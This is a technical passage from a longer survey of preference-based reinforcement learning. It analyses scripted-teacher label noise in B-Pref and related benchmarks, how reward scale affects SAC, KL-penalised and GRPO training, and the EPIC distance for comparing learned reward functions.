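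This rule works only if the zero point of the reward is sensible. Adding 1 to the reward of every step leaves the gap between two equal-length segments unchanged, but in the example it raises R_avg from 400 to 1,400 and the threshold from 2 to 7. Equal would then report ties for gaps between 2 and 7, which it used to label with a preference. Negative rewards cause a different problem, because a skip threshold of 0 turns the skip rule off only if returns cannot fall below zero. The two delivery segments from the first section, worth −2 and −6, both fall below that threshold, so even the Oracle would skip the pair if it followed the algorithm exactly.

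### What wrong labels did to the agents

The benchmark has four tasks. In Walker and Quadruped, from the DeepMind Control Suite, a simulated body learns to walk. In Button Press and Sweep Into, from the Meta-world collection of manipulation tasks, a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole. All four have dense rewards, meaning the agent earns something at most steps rather than only at the end.

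Lee and colleagues compared two learning methods. PrefPPO is their version of Christiano and colleagues' procedure, with a newer training algorithm. PEBBLE, which three of the same researchers had introduced earlier in 2021, changes that procedure in two ways. The agent first explores without labels, earning an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already seen, so that the first clips shown to the teacher are varied. Later it learns from all its stored experience, and the program recomputes the reward of every stored step each time the reward network changes, so that the agent doesn't learn from several outdated rewards at once. To keep the comparison fair, Lee and colleagues started both methods with the same kind of exploration and had the teacher compare pairs of clips on which an ensemble of reward networks disagreed.

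B-Pref ran each combination ten times. For the walking tasks, it divided the agent's true return by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward, so a score of 1 means the two agents did equally well. For the robot arm, it used the share of successful attempts.

PEBBLE outperformed PrefPPO in most of the environments, and by a wide margin on the arm tasks. Both methods performed fairly well with Oracle, Equal and Skip, whose labels are never wrong, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. On Quadruped, Equal and Skip even produced better agents than Oracle. Cheng and colleagues later ran PEBBLE with most of these teachers and also raised the Mistake teacher's error rate. The table gives their averages over five runs, as true returns for the first two tasks and success percentages for the others. In Hammer, the arm drives a screw into a wall.

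| Task | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Quadruped | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Button Press | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 93.1 | 21.6 | 17.8 |
| Hammer | 37.5 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 48.4 | 36.6 | 20.0 | 15.7 |

A 10% label error rate cut the return on Quadruped by more than half, and a 20% rate ruined performance on Button Press. More labels helped only a little. At the 20% rate, doubling the number of labels raised the score on Walker from 490 to 656, but on Button Press only from 21.6% to 26.2%.

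The advantage of Equal and Skip over the Oracle is less certain. The Oracle's five runs on Quadruped had a standard deviation of 194, so a lead of 123 or 156 could be luck. The lead is in the same direction as the earlier result over ten runs, though, and has a plausible explanation. The Oracle labels a close pair like any other, whereas a tie shows that the two returns are close, which gives the learner information about size. Ties also restrain the growth of the learned reward. The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the learned gap is zero, and rises to 2.02 at a gap of 4, whereas the loss on an Oracle label keeps falling as the gap widens. Another result from Lee and colleagues fits this explanation. On Quadruped, asking about the pairs that the learner was least sure of gave the best agents, although the Equal teacher answered more of those questions with a tie.

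The Mistake teacher does damage partly because its errors don't depend on the returns. It prefers the better segment 90% of the time whether the gap is 1 point or 100. If segments A, B and C are in descending order of return and the teacher compares each pair equally often, it prefers A to B with odds of 9 to 1, and B to C with the same odds. Under a Bradley-Terry model, those odds imply 81 to 1 for A over C, but the teacher again gives 9 to 1. The best fit puts B halfway between A and C, with learned gaps of about 1.6 on either side, whatever the true returns are. So even with unlimited labels, the learned reward keeps the order of the segments but not the relative sizes of the gaps between them. With a few hundred labels, most pairs appear only once, and some terrible clips are labeled better than excellent ones.

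Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that one label in ten is random. Lee and colleagues made the same assumption when learning from the Mistake teacher on Walker with 500 labels, but it barely helped. Half of random labels are right by chance, so the assumption accounts for an error rate of only 5%, and this teacher's error rate is 10%.

### A bounded reward, compared by eye

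PEBBLE averages the outputs of three reward networks. Each network ends in a hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which keeps the reward for every step between −1 and 1. Lee and colleagues added this bound to make reward learning more stable. It also limits how large the agent's rewards can become, which Christiano and colleagues did by rescaling.

To check the learned reward, B-Pref trained PEBBLE with the Oracle on all four tasks, ran each finished policy, and plotted the learned and true rewards at each time step. The two curves differ in scale, which the paper attributes to the tanh, but it calls them "reasonably well-aligned".

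The tanh only partly explains the difference in size, because the Oracle's labels would leave the scale undetermined even without it. Of the six teachers, only Stoc produces labels from which the learner could work out the true scale. Stoc uses a rationality constant of 1 and the learner assumes the same value, so with unlimited Stoc labels and no tanh, the learned differences in reward between segments would match the true ones. With the tanh, this fails if the true rewards for single steps span a range wider than 2.

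A bound on the learned reward can preserve the order of the true rewards. If true rewards run from 0 to 10 per step, dividing them all by 10 makes them fit and changes no comparison. But with error-free labels, larger gaps always reduce the loss, so training pushes the outputs towards −1 and 1. Steps worth 7 and 9 might then both receive almost exactly 1, and the learned reward would no longer separate good behaviour from the best. PEBBLE's tanh does less harm than T-REX's sigmoid, which was applied after fitting. The tanh is applied during training, so training on the labels can still correct totals that come out in the wrong order.

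The plots can't show whether this happened, because they cover only the states that a successful policy visits, where the true reward may hardly vary. Suppose a learned reward scores a robot that slides along on its knees as highly as one that walks. The plot for a trained walker would still look perfect, because the walker never slides. Narrow coverage also made Hero's learned reward look accurate in the Atari experiments until a new agent trained on it.

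The curves also compare single steps within an episode. The teacher compared segments, often from different episodes, and a user wants to know whether the reward ranks policies correctly. The learned reward can peak at the same moments as the true reward and still overrate slow walking as a whole. A numerical measure would at least have let readers compare tasks, and tests in 2026 measured PEBBLE's rank agreement. All the published curves come from runs with the Oracle teacher, so they don't show how the learned reward changes when one label in ten is wrong.

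### How random the stochastic teacher is depends on the units

Suppose two segments have true returns of 10 and 10.5. Stoc, with β = 1, prefers the better one 62% of the time. Multiplying the true reward by ten widens the gap to 5, and the same teacher then prefers the better segment 99% of the time, making it almost an oracle. The rescaling doesn't change the task or the ranking of policies.

The other five teachers don't have this problem. Oracle, Mistake and Myopic use only the order of the returns, weighted or not, and Skip and Equal use thresholds that grow in proportion to the reward. Lee and colleagues introduced the adaptive threshold because their tasks had rewards of different scales, but they kept β at 1 throughout. Stoc therefore behaves differently in each task, and a method that does well with it in one task but not in another may just have received fewer wrong labels in the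 first.

Returns can differ considerably between tasks. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) used several of the same tasks. With one label in ten reversed at random, its agents finished with about 850 points per episode on Walker and about 3,800 on Button Press. These figures only suggest how much Stoc's noise might differ between tasks, because they are returns for whole episodes and Stoc's noise depends on gaps between segments.

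Stoc's error rate also depends on segment length. B-Pref uses 50 steps for the walking tasks and 25 for the arm. If one behaviour is better by 0.01 per step, the gap is 0.5 over 50 steps and 0.25 over 25, and Stoc's accuracy falls from 62% to 56%. The error rate may also change during a run, because a policy that has settled into one gait produces segments with similar returns, which Stoc labels almost at random. An experimenter can avoid most of this by setting β relative to the spread of segment returns in each task, or can at least report what share of the labels were wrong.

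### Labels for one segment at a time

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapts the faults of B-Pref's scripted teachers to a simpler question, in which scripted users see one segment and call it good or bad. Each user's hidden score is a weighted average of three features, such as steady posture and energy efficiency, and lies between 0 and 1. A segment is good if it scores above 0.5. The method sorts 30 users into a few groups with similar tastes and learns one reward for each group. Kim and colleagues then evaluate the trained policies by the users' hidden scores.

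In this design, a label depends on how far a score is from a fixed threshold instead of on the difference between two segments' scores. Adding a constant to every learned score changes the predicted labels, so the labels determine this constant, which comparisons of equal-length segments cannot do. The constant is set relative to the user's threshold, which becomes the zero point of the learned reward.

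The five faults needed new definitions:

- The stochastic user calls a segment good with a probability that depends on β times the distance between its score and 0.5.
- The myopic user computes the features with more weight on later steps.
- The mistaken user reverses the label with a fixed probability.
- Skipping removes labels at random, without regard to quality.
- Near the threshold, the label becomes 0.5 instead of good or bad.

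The Skip teacher has changed the most. In B-Pref, it omits comparisons between two bad clips, which may be why it helped on Quadruped. The other version removes comparisons at random, which just leaves less data, so their results should not be compared.

The stochastic user shows the scale problem. With β = 1, a teacher is almost always right when returns differ by 5 points. Kim and colleagues kept β = 1 for their milder noise setting, but no score can be more than 0.5 from the threshold, so the user's answers are close to coin flips. It calls even a perfect segment good only 62% of the time, and a typical segment less often. In the harsher setting, β = 0.5 lowers that limit to 56%.

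Kim and colleagues report that the noise changed 16% of labels in the milder setting and 28% in the harsher one. They picked one of the five faults at random for each label, so about a fifth of the labels came from the stochastic user. At least 38% of those must be wrong, which accounts for 7.6 of the 16 percentage points. Deliberate reversals, at a rate of 10%, account for only 2. The stochastic user therefore causes almost half of the changed labels, if not more, even though its parameter setting looks mild.

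### Mistakes that depend on the behaviour

The Mistake teacher is as likely to err on an obvious pair as on a difficult one. Li and colleagues replace its constant error rate with a function N(σ₁, σ₂), the probability that the teacher reverses the correct label for this particular pair. If T₀ is the error-free teacher, the faulty one is

$$T(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = T_0(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2)\,(1-N) + T_0(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1)\,N$$

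When N is constant, this is the same as the Mistake teacher. When N depends on what happens in the segments, they call the errors feature-dependent noise. In one version, the teacher errs more often when the segments are similar, measured by the distance between either their recorded states and actions or compressed forms of them. In another, it errs when the torques on the joints differ greatly in size, on the theory that such movement looks unstable to a person. A third reverses the labels of the pairs whose segments score closest under the current learned reward, and hybrid versions combine this with one of the others.

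Stoc fits the definition too, since its error rate is 38% at a gap of 0.5 and under 1% at a gap of 5. But Stoc's error rate never exceeds one half, so the majority label is right if it labels the same pair many times. The third version reverses every pair within its band, so repeated labels for such a pair would all be wrong.

Li and colleagues tested these teachers on RIME, a method that Cheng and colleagues built on PEBBLE to handle wrong labels. RIME computes how probable each label is under the current learned reward. It trains on labels that are probable enough and reverses any with a probability below one in a thousand. The reversal rule is sensitive to scale, because it applies once the learned returns differ by about 6.9 in the opposite direction to the label. If the learned reward were larger but kept the same order, RIME would reverse more labels.

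The filter works well for wrong labels on obvious pairs, because the learned reward gives them a low probability. It is much less likely to catch wrong labels on close pairs. By the end of training, RIME on Walker accepted any label with a probability above about 38%. If the learned reward rates two segments as equal, the right and wrong labels both have a probability of 50%, so both pass.

The table gives average true returns with 30% of the labels wrong, over five runs. "Uniform" is the Mistake teacher at that error rate.

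| Which pairs the teacher gets wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar segments | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Very different torques | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Close under the learned reward | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar and close under the learned reward | 369 | 295 | 156 |

On HalfCheetah and Quadruped, all four kinds of feature-dependent error did more harm than the same number of uniform errors, but on Walker none of them did. Across eight kinds of noise (including one designed to evade RIME's filter) and the three walking and running tasks, Li and colleagues found a lower average return than under uniform noise in 83% of comparisons at an error rate of 10%, 46% at 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. The standard deviations often exceed 100 points, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance. Li and colleagues also tried different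 weightings for one hybrid and reported what they call the optimum for each task and error rate, which probably means the most harmful. This makes the hybrid look more harmful than it would with a weighting fixed in advance. The broader conclusion, that robustness to Mistake does not guarantee robustness to other errors, is safer. On HalfCheetah, RIME was not consistently the best method in 94% of cases, although its three rivals had no filter at all.

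When a language model acts as the teacher, its error rate alone is also a poor guide to how well the agent will do. Li and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 VL, a family of image-reading models, compare pictures from CartPole, where a cart must keep a pole upright. The smallest model got 46% of its labels wrong, yet the agent reached a return of −201, against −2,237 with the same share of uniform errors. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of pictures with the pole at similar angles, so the learned reward could still distinguish an upright pole from a falling one. The middle-sized model got only 7% wrong, but the agent's return was worse than with uniform errors, at −158 against −22. The larger models had only one run each, so this reversal may be due to chance.

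## Scores from 0 to 10: whether a difference in scale affects the trained policy

In the B-Pref plots, PEBBLE's learned reward had a different scale from the true reward, but its agents still learned their tasks. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) report the same result for a method that learns from scores in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, and they conclude that the difference in scale did no harm. Whether such a difference is harmless in general depends on the algorithm that trains the agent.

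### From scores to softened labels

The teacher in this method gives a whole episode a score from 0 to 10. In most of the experiments, the teacher is a program that maps the episode's true return linearly onto that scale. If returns run from 0 to 4,000, for example, an episode with a return of 2,800 scores 7. Multiplying the true reward by ten also multiplies each return and the range of returns by ten, so the scores stay the same.

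Perfect scores of this kind give more than an ordering, because equal differences in score mean equal differences in return. The scores of 250 episodes therefore give all 250 returns, up to a scale factor and a constant. Some earlier methods, including the one in *Score-based inverse reinforcement learning* (El Asri, Piot and colleagues, 2016), fit a reward to the scores directly. Liu and colleagues instead turn the scores into pairs and train the reward network on them with the Bradley-Terry loss. Each new episode forms a pair with every earlier one, so 250 scores yield 31,125 pairs.

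Since people can't score hundreds of episodes accurately, the method softens the label of each pair. An ordinary label is 1 for the better episode and 0 for the worse one. If the scores differ by d, Liu and colleagues take away a share ε of the label and split it evenly between the two episodes:

$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{(d+2)^2},\qquad \text{label of the better episode}=1-\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

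For scores of 7 and 4, d is 3 and ε is 1/25, or 0.04, so the better episode gets a label of 0.98 and the other gets 0.02. The better episode's label is 0.92 for scores of 7 and 6.5, and 0.997 for scores of 10 and 0. According to the paper, labels approach 0.5 when the scores are similar, but under the formula the better episode's label is never below 0.875, because ε cannot exceed one quarter.

Softened labels, unlike error-free ones, also limit the size of the learned reward. The loss on a pair labelled 0.98 is lowest when the learned returns differ by log(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9, and a wider gap increases the loss. If three episodes score 0, 5 and 10, the best fit puts the learned returns of the first and last about 8.6 apart, even if their true returns are thousands of points apart. The learned scale comes from the scoring range and the constant 2 in the formula, so there is no reason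 to expect it to match the true scale.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with PEBBLE on two MuJoCo tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, and two Meta-world tasks, Button Press and Sweep Into. Their method did as well or better on all four, although PEBBLE received more than three times as many labels. The difference in effort is smaller than that ratio, because a PEBBLE label requires watching two 50-step segments, while a score requires watching an episode of up to 300 steps. The total amount of footage may have been about the same.

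### Scores with errors in them

To imitate an imprecise person, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the program's scores and used steps of 0.5. With a noise variance of 0.4, Kendall's tau-b between the noisy and perfect scores was about 0.8, so the noisy scores put about 90% of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties. With a variance of 0.8, tau-b was about 0.65, which corresponds to about 82% of pairs. These coefficients measure the quality of the teacher, and the paper gives none for the learned reward.

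The agents did only slightly worse with the milder noise than with perfect scores. B-Pref's Mistake teacher reduced performance much more at similar error rates, but it also mislabels pairs in which one option is clearly better, whereas noise in the scores mostly swaps the order of episodes of similar quality.

Liu and colleagues then compared their softened labels with ordinary labels and with labels softened by a fixed amount, on HalfCheetah and Button Press. Their version did best on both tasks at a variance of 0.4. At 0.8 it did best on Button Press but had no advantage over ordinary labels on HalfCheetah. Each result comes from three runs, so small differences mean little. The formula is too confident about close pairs. If two noisy scores differ by 0.5 at a variance of 0.4, the softened label is 0.92, but the higher score belongs to the better episode only about 71% of the time, assuming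 that all true scores are equally common.

A small test on Button Press with human users produced good policies from about 300 scores. The paper mentions two users in its description of the test but four in its results. To help users stay consistent, the scoring screen showed four earlier episodes with their scores, which users could revise.

### Learned and true rewards compared

To compare the learned and true rewards directly, Liu and colleagues trained agents on the true reward and collected episodes of varied quality. They plotted each episode's true return against its learned return, using a reward learned from 250 scores on HalfCheetah and one learned from 500 on Button Press. They report that the two returns were strongly correlated but had very different scales. They write that "this difference had no effect on policy learning performance".

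They also compared the rewards step by step within single episodes, after multiplying the learned rewards by a coefficient to match the true scale, and describe the resulting curves as well-aligned. Because of this rescaling, the curves can only show whether the two rewards rise and fall together, as with the rescaled T-REX plots. If multiplication alone was enough to align them, the zero point of the learned reward must also have been about right. The labels can't have ensured this, because all episodes of a task had the same length.

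The paper does not report a correlation coefficient, the size of the scale difference, or whether the same multiplier applied to every episode. As in the D-REX plots, the episodes came from agents trained on the true reward, so they are unlikely to include behaviour that exploits errors in the learned reward.

Agents trained on the learned reward eventually matched agents trained on the true one with the same settings, which is evidence that scale had no effect. They took longer, which Liu and colleagues attribute to having to learn the reward first. A badly scaled reward could also slow an agent down, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. A direct test would be to multiply one finished reward by 0.1, 1 and 10 and train new agents on each version.

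### What multiplying a reward changes

Suppose an agent maximises only expected return. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant c multiplies every policy's expected return by c, so the best policy stays the same. Liu and colleagues are therefore right in this setting, whatever the scale.

Their agents used soft actor-critic (SAC), which has a second goal. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, designed it to maximise the return plus an entropy bonus. The entropy ℋ of a policy in a given state is highest when all actions are equally likely. A weight α, called the temperature, sets how much it counts. With the reward multiplied by c, the objective is the expected value of

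$$\sum_t\left(c\,r_t+\alpha\,\mathcal H_t\right)=c\sum_t\left(r_t+\frac{\alpha}{c}\,\mathcal H_t\right)$$

The factor c in front of the second sum doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as dividing the entropy weight by c. If the learned reward is one tenth of the true reward, training gives randomness ten times as much weight relative to the true reward.

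The same algebra applies to language models, where engineers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from a reference model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without this penalty the model may exploit errors in the learned reward. The penalty is a weight λ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference. Multiplying the reward by c has the same effect on the best policy as dividing λ by c.

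A single choice between two actions shows how large the effect can be. Let the better action earn g more than the other, and let p be the probability of choosing it. The agent maximises pg + αℋ(p), and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{g}{\alpha}$$

With a KL penalty, the odds start from the reference model's probability q instead of from an even split:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\frac{g}{\lambda}$$

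*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives this second formula for pairs of responses. The formula follows from a more general result, which *EXACT* (2026) derives step by step. According to that result, the best policy's probabilities are the reference probabilities, each multiplied by exp(reward/λ) and then rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose the true rewards are 1 and 0, both weights are 0.2, and q is 20%. The table gives the probability of choosing the better action when the learned reward is a multiple of the true one.

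| Learned reward ÷ true reward | With the entropy bonus | With the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| 0.1 | 62.2% | 29.2% |
| 0.01 | 51.2% | 20.8% |

All four rewards order the two actions correctly and correlate perfectly with the true reward. With the smallest one, however, the first agent still chooses almost at random and the second stays close to its reference model. Reducing both weights to 0.02 would return the third row to 99.3% and 97.4%.

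Always taking the most likely action after training removes the policy's randomness. That works in the table's first column, but it can fail when the task has several steps. Suppose one route ends at once with a reward of 1, and another ends with a reward of 0.5 after a choice among four equally good actions. With α = 0.2, that choice adds an entropy bonus of 0.2 × log 4, or about 0.28. Under the true reward, the second route is worth 0.78, so the agent usually takes the first. If the learned reward is one tenth as large, the first route is worth 0.1 and the second is worth 0.05 + 0.28 = 0.33, so the most likely action is the wrong one.

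Haarnoja and colleagues found this sensitivity in practice. On Ant, agents trained with a small reward scale acted almost at random. Agents trained with a large one learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in poor behaviour because they had stopped exploring. The researchers multiplied the reward by 5 for four of their six tasks, by 10 for one version of Humanoid and by 20 for the other. They described the reward scale as the only setting that needed tuning.

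### Tuning the entropy weight automatically

Later that year, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) replaced the fixed temperature with a target entropy. The agent maximises its expected return while keeping its average entropy at or above the target. The temperature α becomes the multiplier that enforces this constraint. During training, the algorithm raises α when the policy is less random than the target and lowers it when the policy is more random.

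With a constraint on entropy, the best policy does not depend on the scale of the reward. The constraint does not involve the reward, so multiplying the reward by c leaves the same policy optimal and changes the temperature, the multiplier that enforces the constraint, from α to cα. In the two-action example, an agent whose entropy target corresponds to choosing the better action 99.3% of the time needs a temperature of 0.2 under the true reward. Under the copy one tenth as large, it behaves the same way with a temperature of 0.02.

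Automatic tuning of the temperature would explain why Liu and colleagues' agents did well despite the difference in scale. Liu and colleagues cite the original version of SAC, which has a fixed temperature, and do not say whether their code adjusted it. If the temperature was fixed, similar results at very different scales would be surprising.

Reward scale can affect learning even when the algorithm tunes its temperature automatically. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that learns to walk with such a version of SAC. The physical robot learned poorly at the original reward scale. The researchers settled on a reward 100 times as large, and learning became consistent across runs. In simulations with 30 random seeds, a larger scale also led to faster learning.

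One possible reason is that the temperature takes time to adjust. If each update changes the logarithm of α by about 0.001, a hundredfold change in α takes about 4,600 updates, and a robot that acts every 0.12 seconds takes only 40,000 steps in an 80-minute trial. Learning the reward during training makes the adjustment harder, because the right temperature changes whenever the scale of the learned reward does. The adjustment may also be unreliable. *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (2026) reports that the standard rule was sometimes unstable in its experiments and sometimes changed the temperature too aggressively.

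Other settings in the algorithm may depend on scale too. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements* (2023) describes a variant of SAC that predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. The first version clipped extreme returns at a fixed bound, set to 20 in the paper's experiments. That bound hardly matters if returns vary by 5 points, but it cuts off most of the variation if they vary by 500. Users therefore often had to rescale the reward by hand for each task, even though the temperature was tuned automatically. The revised version sets the bound at three times the predicted standard deviation, so it grows with the reward.

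### Training speed and the optimiser

The equivalence between reward scale and penalty weight holds for the best policy, which an agent may never reach. Multiplying both the reward and the penalty by ten does not change the best policy, but it makes the gradient ten times as large, so plain gradient descent takes steps ten times as long. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam remove most of this difference by dividing each step by the recent size of the gradient.

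*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) measured this effect in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO has one coefficient, equal to the KL weight divided by the scale of the noise in the labels. In theory, a smaller coefficient lets the model move further from the reference model. But the coefficient also multiplies the gradient, so under plain gradient descent a very small one leaves the model almost where it started.

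Kruzhilov trained a four-billion-parameter model at several values of the coefficient and averaged the main runs over five seeds. The model barely changed at 0.0005. Its KL divergence from the reference peaked at 0.83 per token at a coefficient of 0.002, then fell to 0.54 at 0.01. The initial gradient was proportional to the coefficient to within about 2%. With an adaptive optimiser, the model failed to change only at much smaller coefficients. An engineer who gets worse results after changing the scale may therefore need to adjust the learning rate rather than the penalty.

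Two training procedures with the same best policy can also produce models of different quality. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines replacing the reference model with the current one after each round of training. In theory, k rounds with weight λ lead to the same policy as one round with weight λ/k, or one round with weight λ and a reward k times as large. In the experiments, the two procedures reached similar learned rewards, but replacing the reference model led to a significantly higher true reward.

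### What normalising the reward removes

Christiano and colleagues normalised all predicted rewards together, which removes the network's own scale. The standard deviation they chose for the normalised rewards then determines how much the entropy bonus matters relative to reward.

Language-model training often uses a more local version. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several responses to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) writes this as

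$$a_i=\frac{r_i-\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}$$

and keeps the KL penalty as a separate term. A reward model with outputs ten times as large gives exactly the same aᵢ, so the balance with the penalty doesn't change.

This division also removes differences between prompts in how far apart the rewards are. If two responses to one prompt have rewards of 5 and 0, and two responses to another have 0.51 and 0.50, both pairs become +1 and −1. With groups of two, only the order within each pair remains. A trivial difference then affects training as much as a large one, and may move the model in the wrong direction if it is smaller than the reward model's error. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that subtracting the average without dividing, and using the ordinary KL penalty, gives an objective close to the usual one. The relative sizes of the rewards then affect training again, but so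 does their overall scale.

Normalising within a group cannot correct a scale mismatch between rewards once the engineer has added them together. Suppose response A has a quality score of 3 and fails a safety check worth 1 point, while response B has a quality score of 1 and passes. A wins by 3 to 2. If the quality model's outputs were one tenth as large, B would win by 1.1 to 0.3, even though the quality model would still rank A above B. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which combines yes-or-no checks with a reward model's outputs, addresses this problem by putting the rewards on a common scale before adding them. It does this using statistics from responses that the policy wrote before training. These statistics stay fixed because recomputing them as the policy changes would keep altering what it is trained to maximise.

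## EPIC: a distance that ignores scale and shaping, tested in a maze

A measure that counts differences in scale or potential shaping as errors can penalise a good reward function. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distance that ignores both, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). An evaluator can compute it without training a policy.

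### Why a trained policy is an unreliable test

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching the rollouts (the episodes the policy produces). Gleave and colleagues point out that this test can give both false negatives and false positives. A false negative occurs when the training algorithm fails to maximise a correct reward, and the evaluator sees bad behaviour and rejects the reward. The scale effects in soft actor-critic can cause this.

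A wrong reward can also produce good rollouts, giving a false positive. Suppose an agent can reach three states, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. The learned reward ranks A first but C above B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, so the rollouts look perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, an agent following the same reward goes to C, the worst of the three.

Training policies is also slow. For 25 comparisons among five rewards in a simple control task, EPIC took 17 seconds at low precision and just under two hours at high precision. Gleave and colleagues estimate that training a policy three times on each reward would have taken about four hours.

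### Removing the shaping

EPIC treats two rewards as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a shaping term. Equivalent rewards have the same best policies whatever the starting states and however actions change the state. To give them a distance of zero, EPIC first replaces each reward by a standard version without shaping, a step called canonicalisation:

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma L(s') - L(s) - \gamma \bar{L}$$

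Here L(x) is the average reward for leaving state x when the action and the next state are independent random draws. L̄ is the average of L over states drawn from the same distribution as the next states. In their conference slides, Gleave and colleagues describe the result as the shaped version in which the average reward for leaving any state is zero.

The table shows how shaping cancels. Let m be the average of the potential Φ over that distribution of states.

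| Term in the formula | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γL(s′) | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
| −L(s) | Φ(s) − γm |
| −γL̄ | γm − γ²m |

Each of the four quantities in the second column appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the additions sum to zero. The canonical version is therefore the same with or without shaping.

EPIC also ignores a constant added to the reward at every step. If the discount factor γ is below 1 and episodes never end, adding c per step is the same as shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. In the delivery game from the first section, episodes do end, and adding 2 per step changes the best policy. An evaluator could still use EPIC there by treating the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves and where the reward is always zero. The 2 points are then added to every step except those in the final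 state, so EPIC can detect the change if the comparison includes steps in that state.

### A distance between two canonical rewards

The evaluator next draws transitions (a state, an action and the next state) from a chosen coverage distribution and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards on them. The EPIC distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. Like the correlation, it ignores positive rescaling.

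The EPIC distance can be computed by hand in a case with two states. A robot moves between a dock and a shelf, or stays where it is, with γ = 0.5. The true reward is 4 for moving from the dock to the shelf and 0 otherwise, so the robot should shuttle between them. A second reward is equivalent: it halves the true reward and adds shaping with a potential of 4 at the shelf and 0 at the dock. A third reward is 4 for staying at the shelf and 0 otherwise. All distributions are uniform.

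| Transition | True | Copy | Third | True, canonical | Copy, canonical | Third, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dock to dock | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| dock to shelf | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| shelf to dock | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
| shelf to shelf | 0 | −2 | 4 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 2.5 |

Under the true reward, the average for leaving the dock is 2, the average for leaving the shelf is 0, and the overall average is 1. The canonical value of moving from dock to shelf is therefore 4 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The copy's canonical values are exactly half the true ones, so its distance from the true reward is 0. Without canonicalisation, the same formula would give 0.25, because the raw rewards correlate at only 0.88. The third reward's canonical values correlate with the true ones at −0.12, so its distance is 0.75.

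In larger tasks, the evaluator estimates the averages from samples. It draws each next state independently of the current one, so the samples include impossible jumps between distant states. Gleave and colleagues count this as an advantage, because such transitions may become possible in another environment. However, the distance then depends partly on a network's outputs for inputs unlike any in its training data. Yu and colleagues describe a later distance, DARD, that accounts for the environment's dynamics when removing shaping.

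### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. Let π_A and π_B be the best policies under rewards R_A and R_B. With finitely many states and actions, the return under R_A lost by following π_B is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

Here ‖R_A‖₂ is the root mean square of the reward over the coverage distribution. K measures how well that distribution covers the two policies. At every time step, the probability that either policy makes a given transition must be at most K times that transition's probability in the coverage distribution. If a policy uses a transition that the distribution leaves out, no K is large enough, so the guarantee does not apply.

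The proof first shows that a single policy's returns under two rewards differ by at most the average gap between the rewards on its transitions, summed over time with discounting. A factor of K converts this into the average gap over the coverage distribution. Applying the argument to the best policy for each reward gives a factor of 2. Converting the gap into an EPIC distance gives another 2, and undoing the canonicalisation and rescaling gives at most 4, so the factors multiply to 16.

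The bound is very loose. For the third reward in the robot example, K is 4, the root mean square is 2 and the distance is 0.75, so the bound is 192. A robot that starts at the dock and follows the third reward's best policy earns 4 once and then stays at the shelf. Shuttling is worth 5.33, so the actual regret is 1.33.

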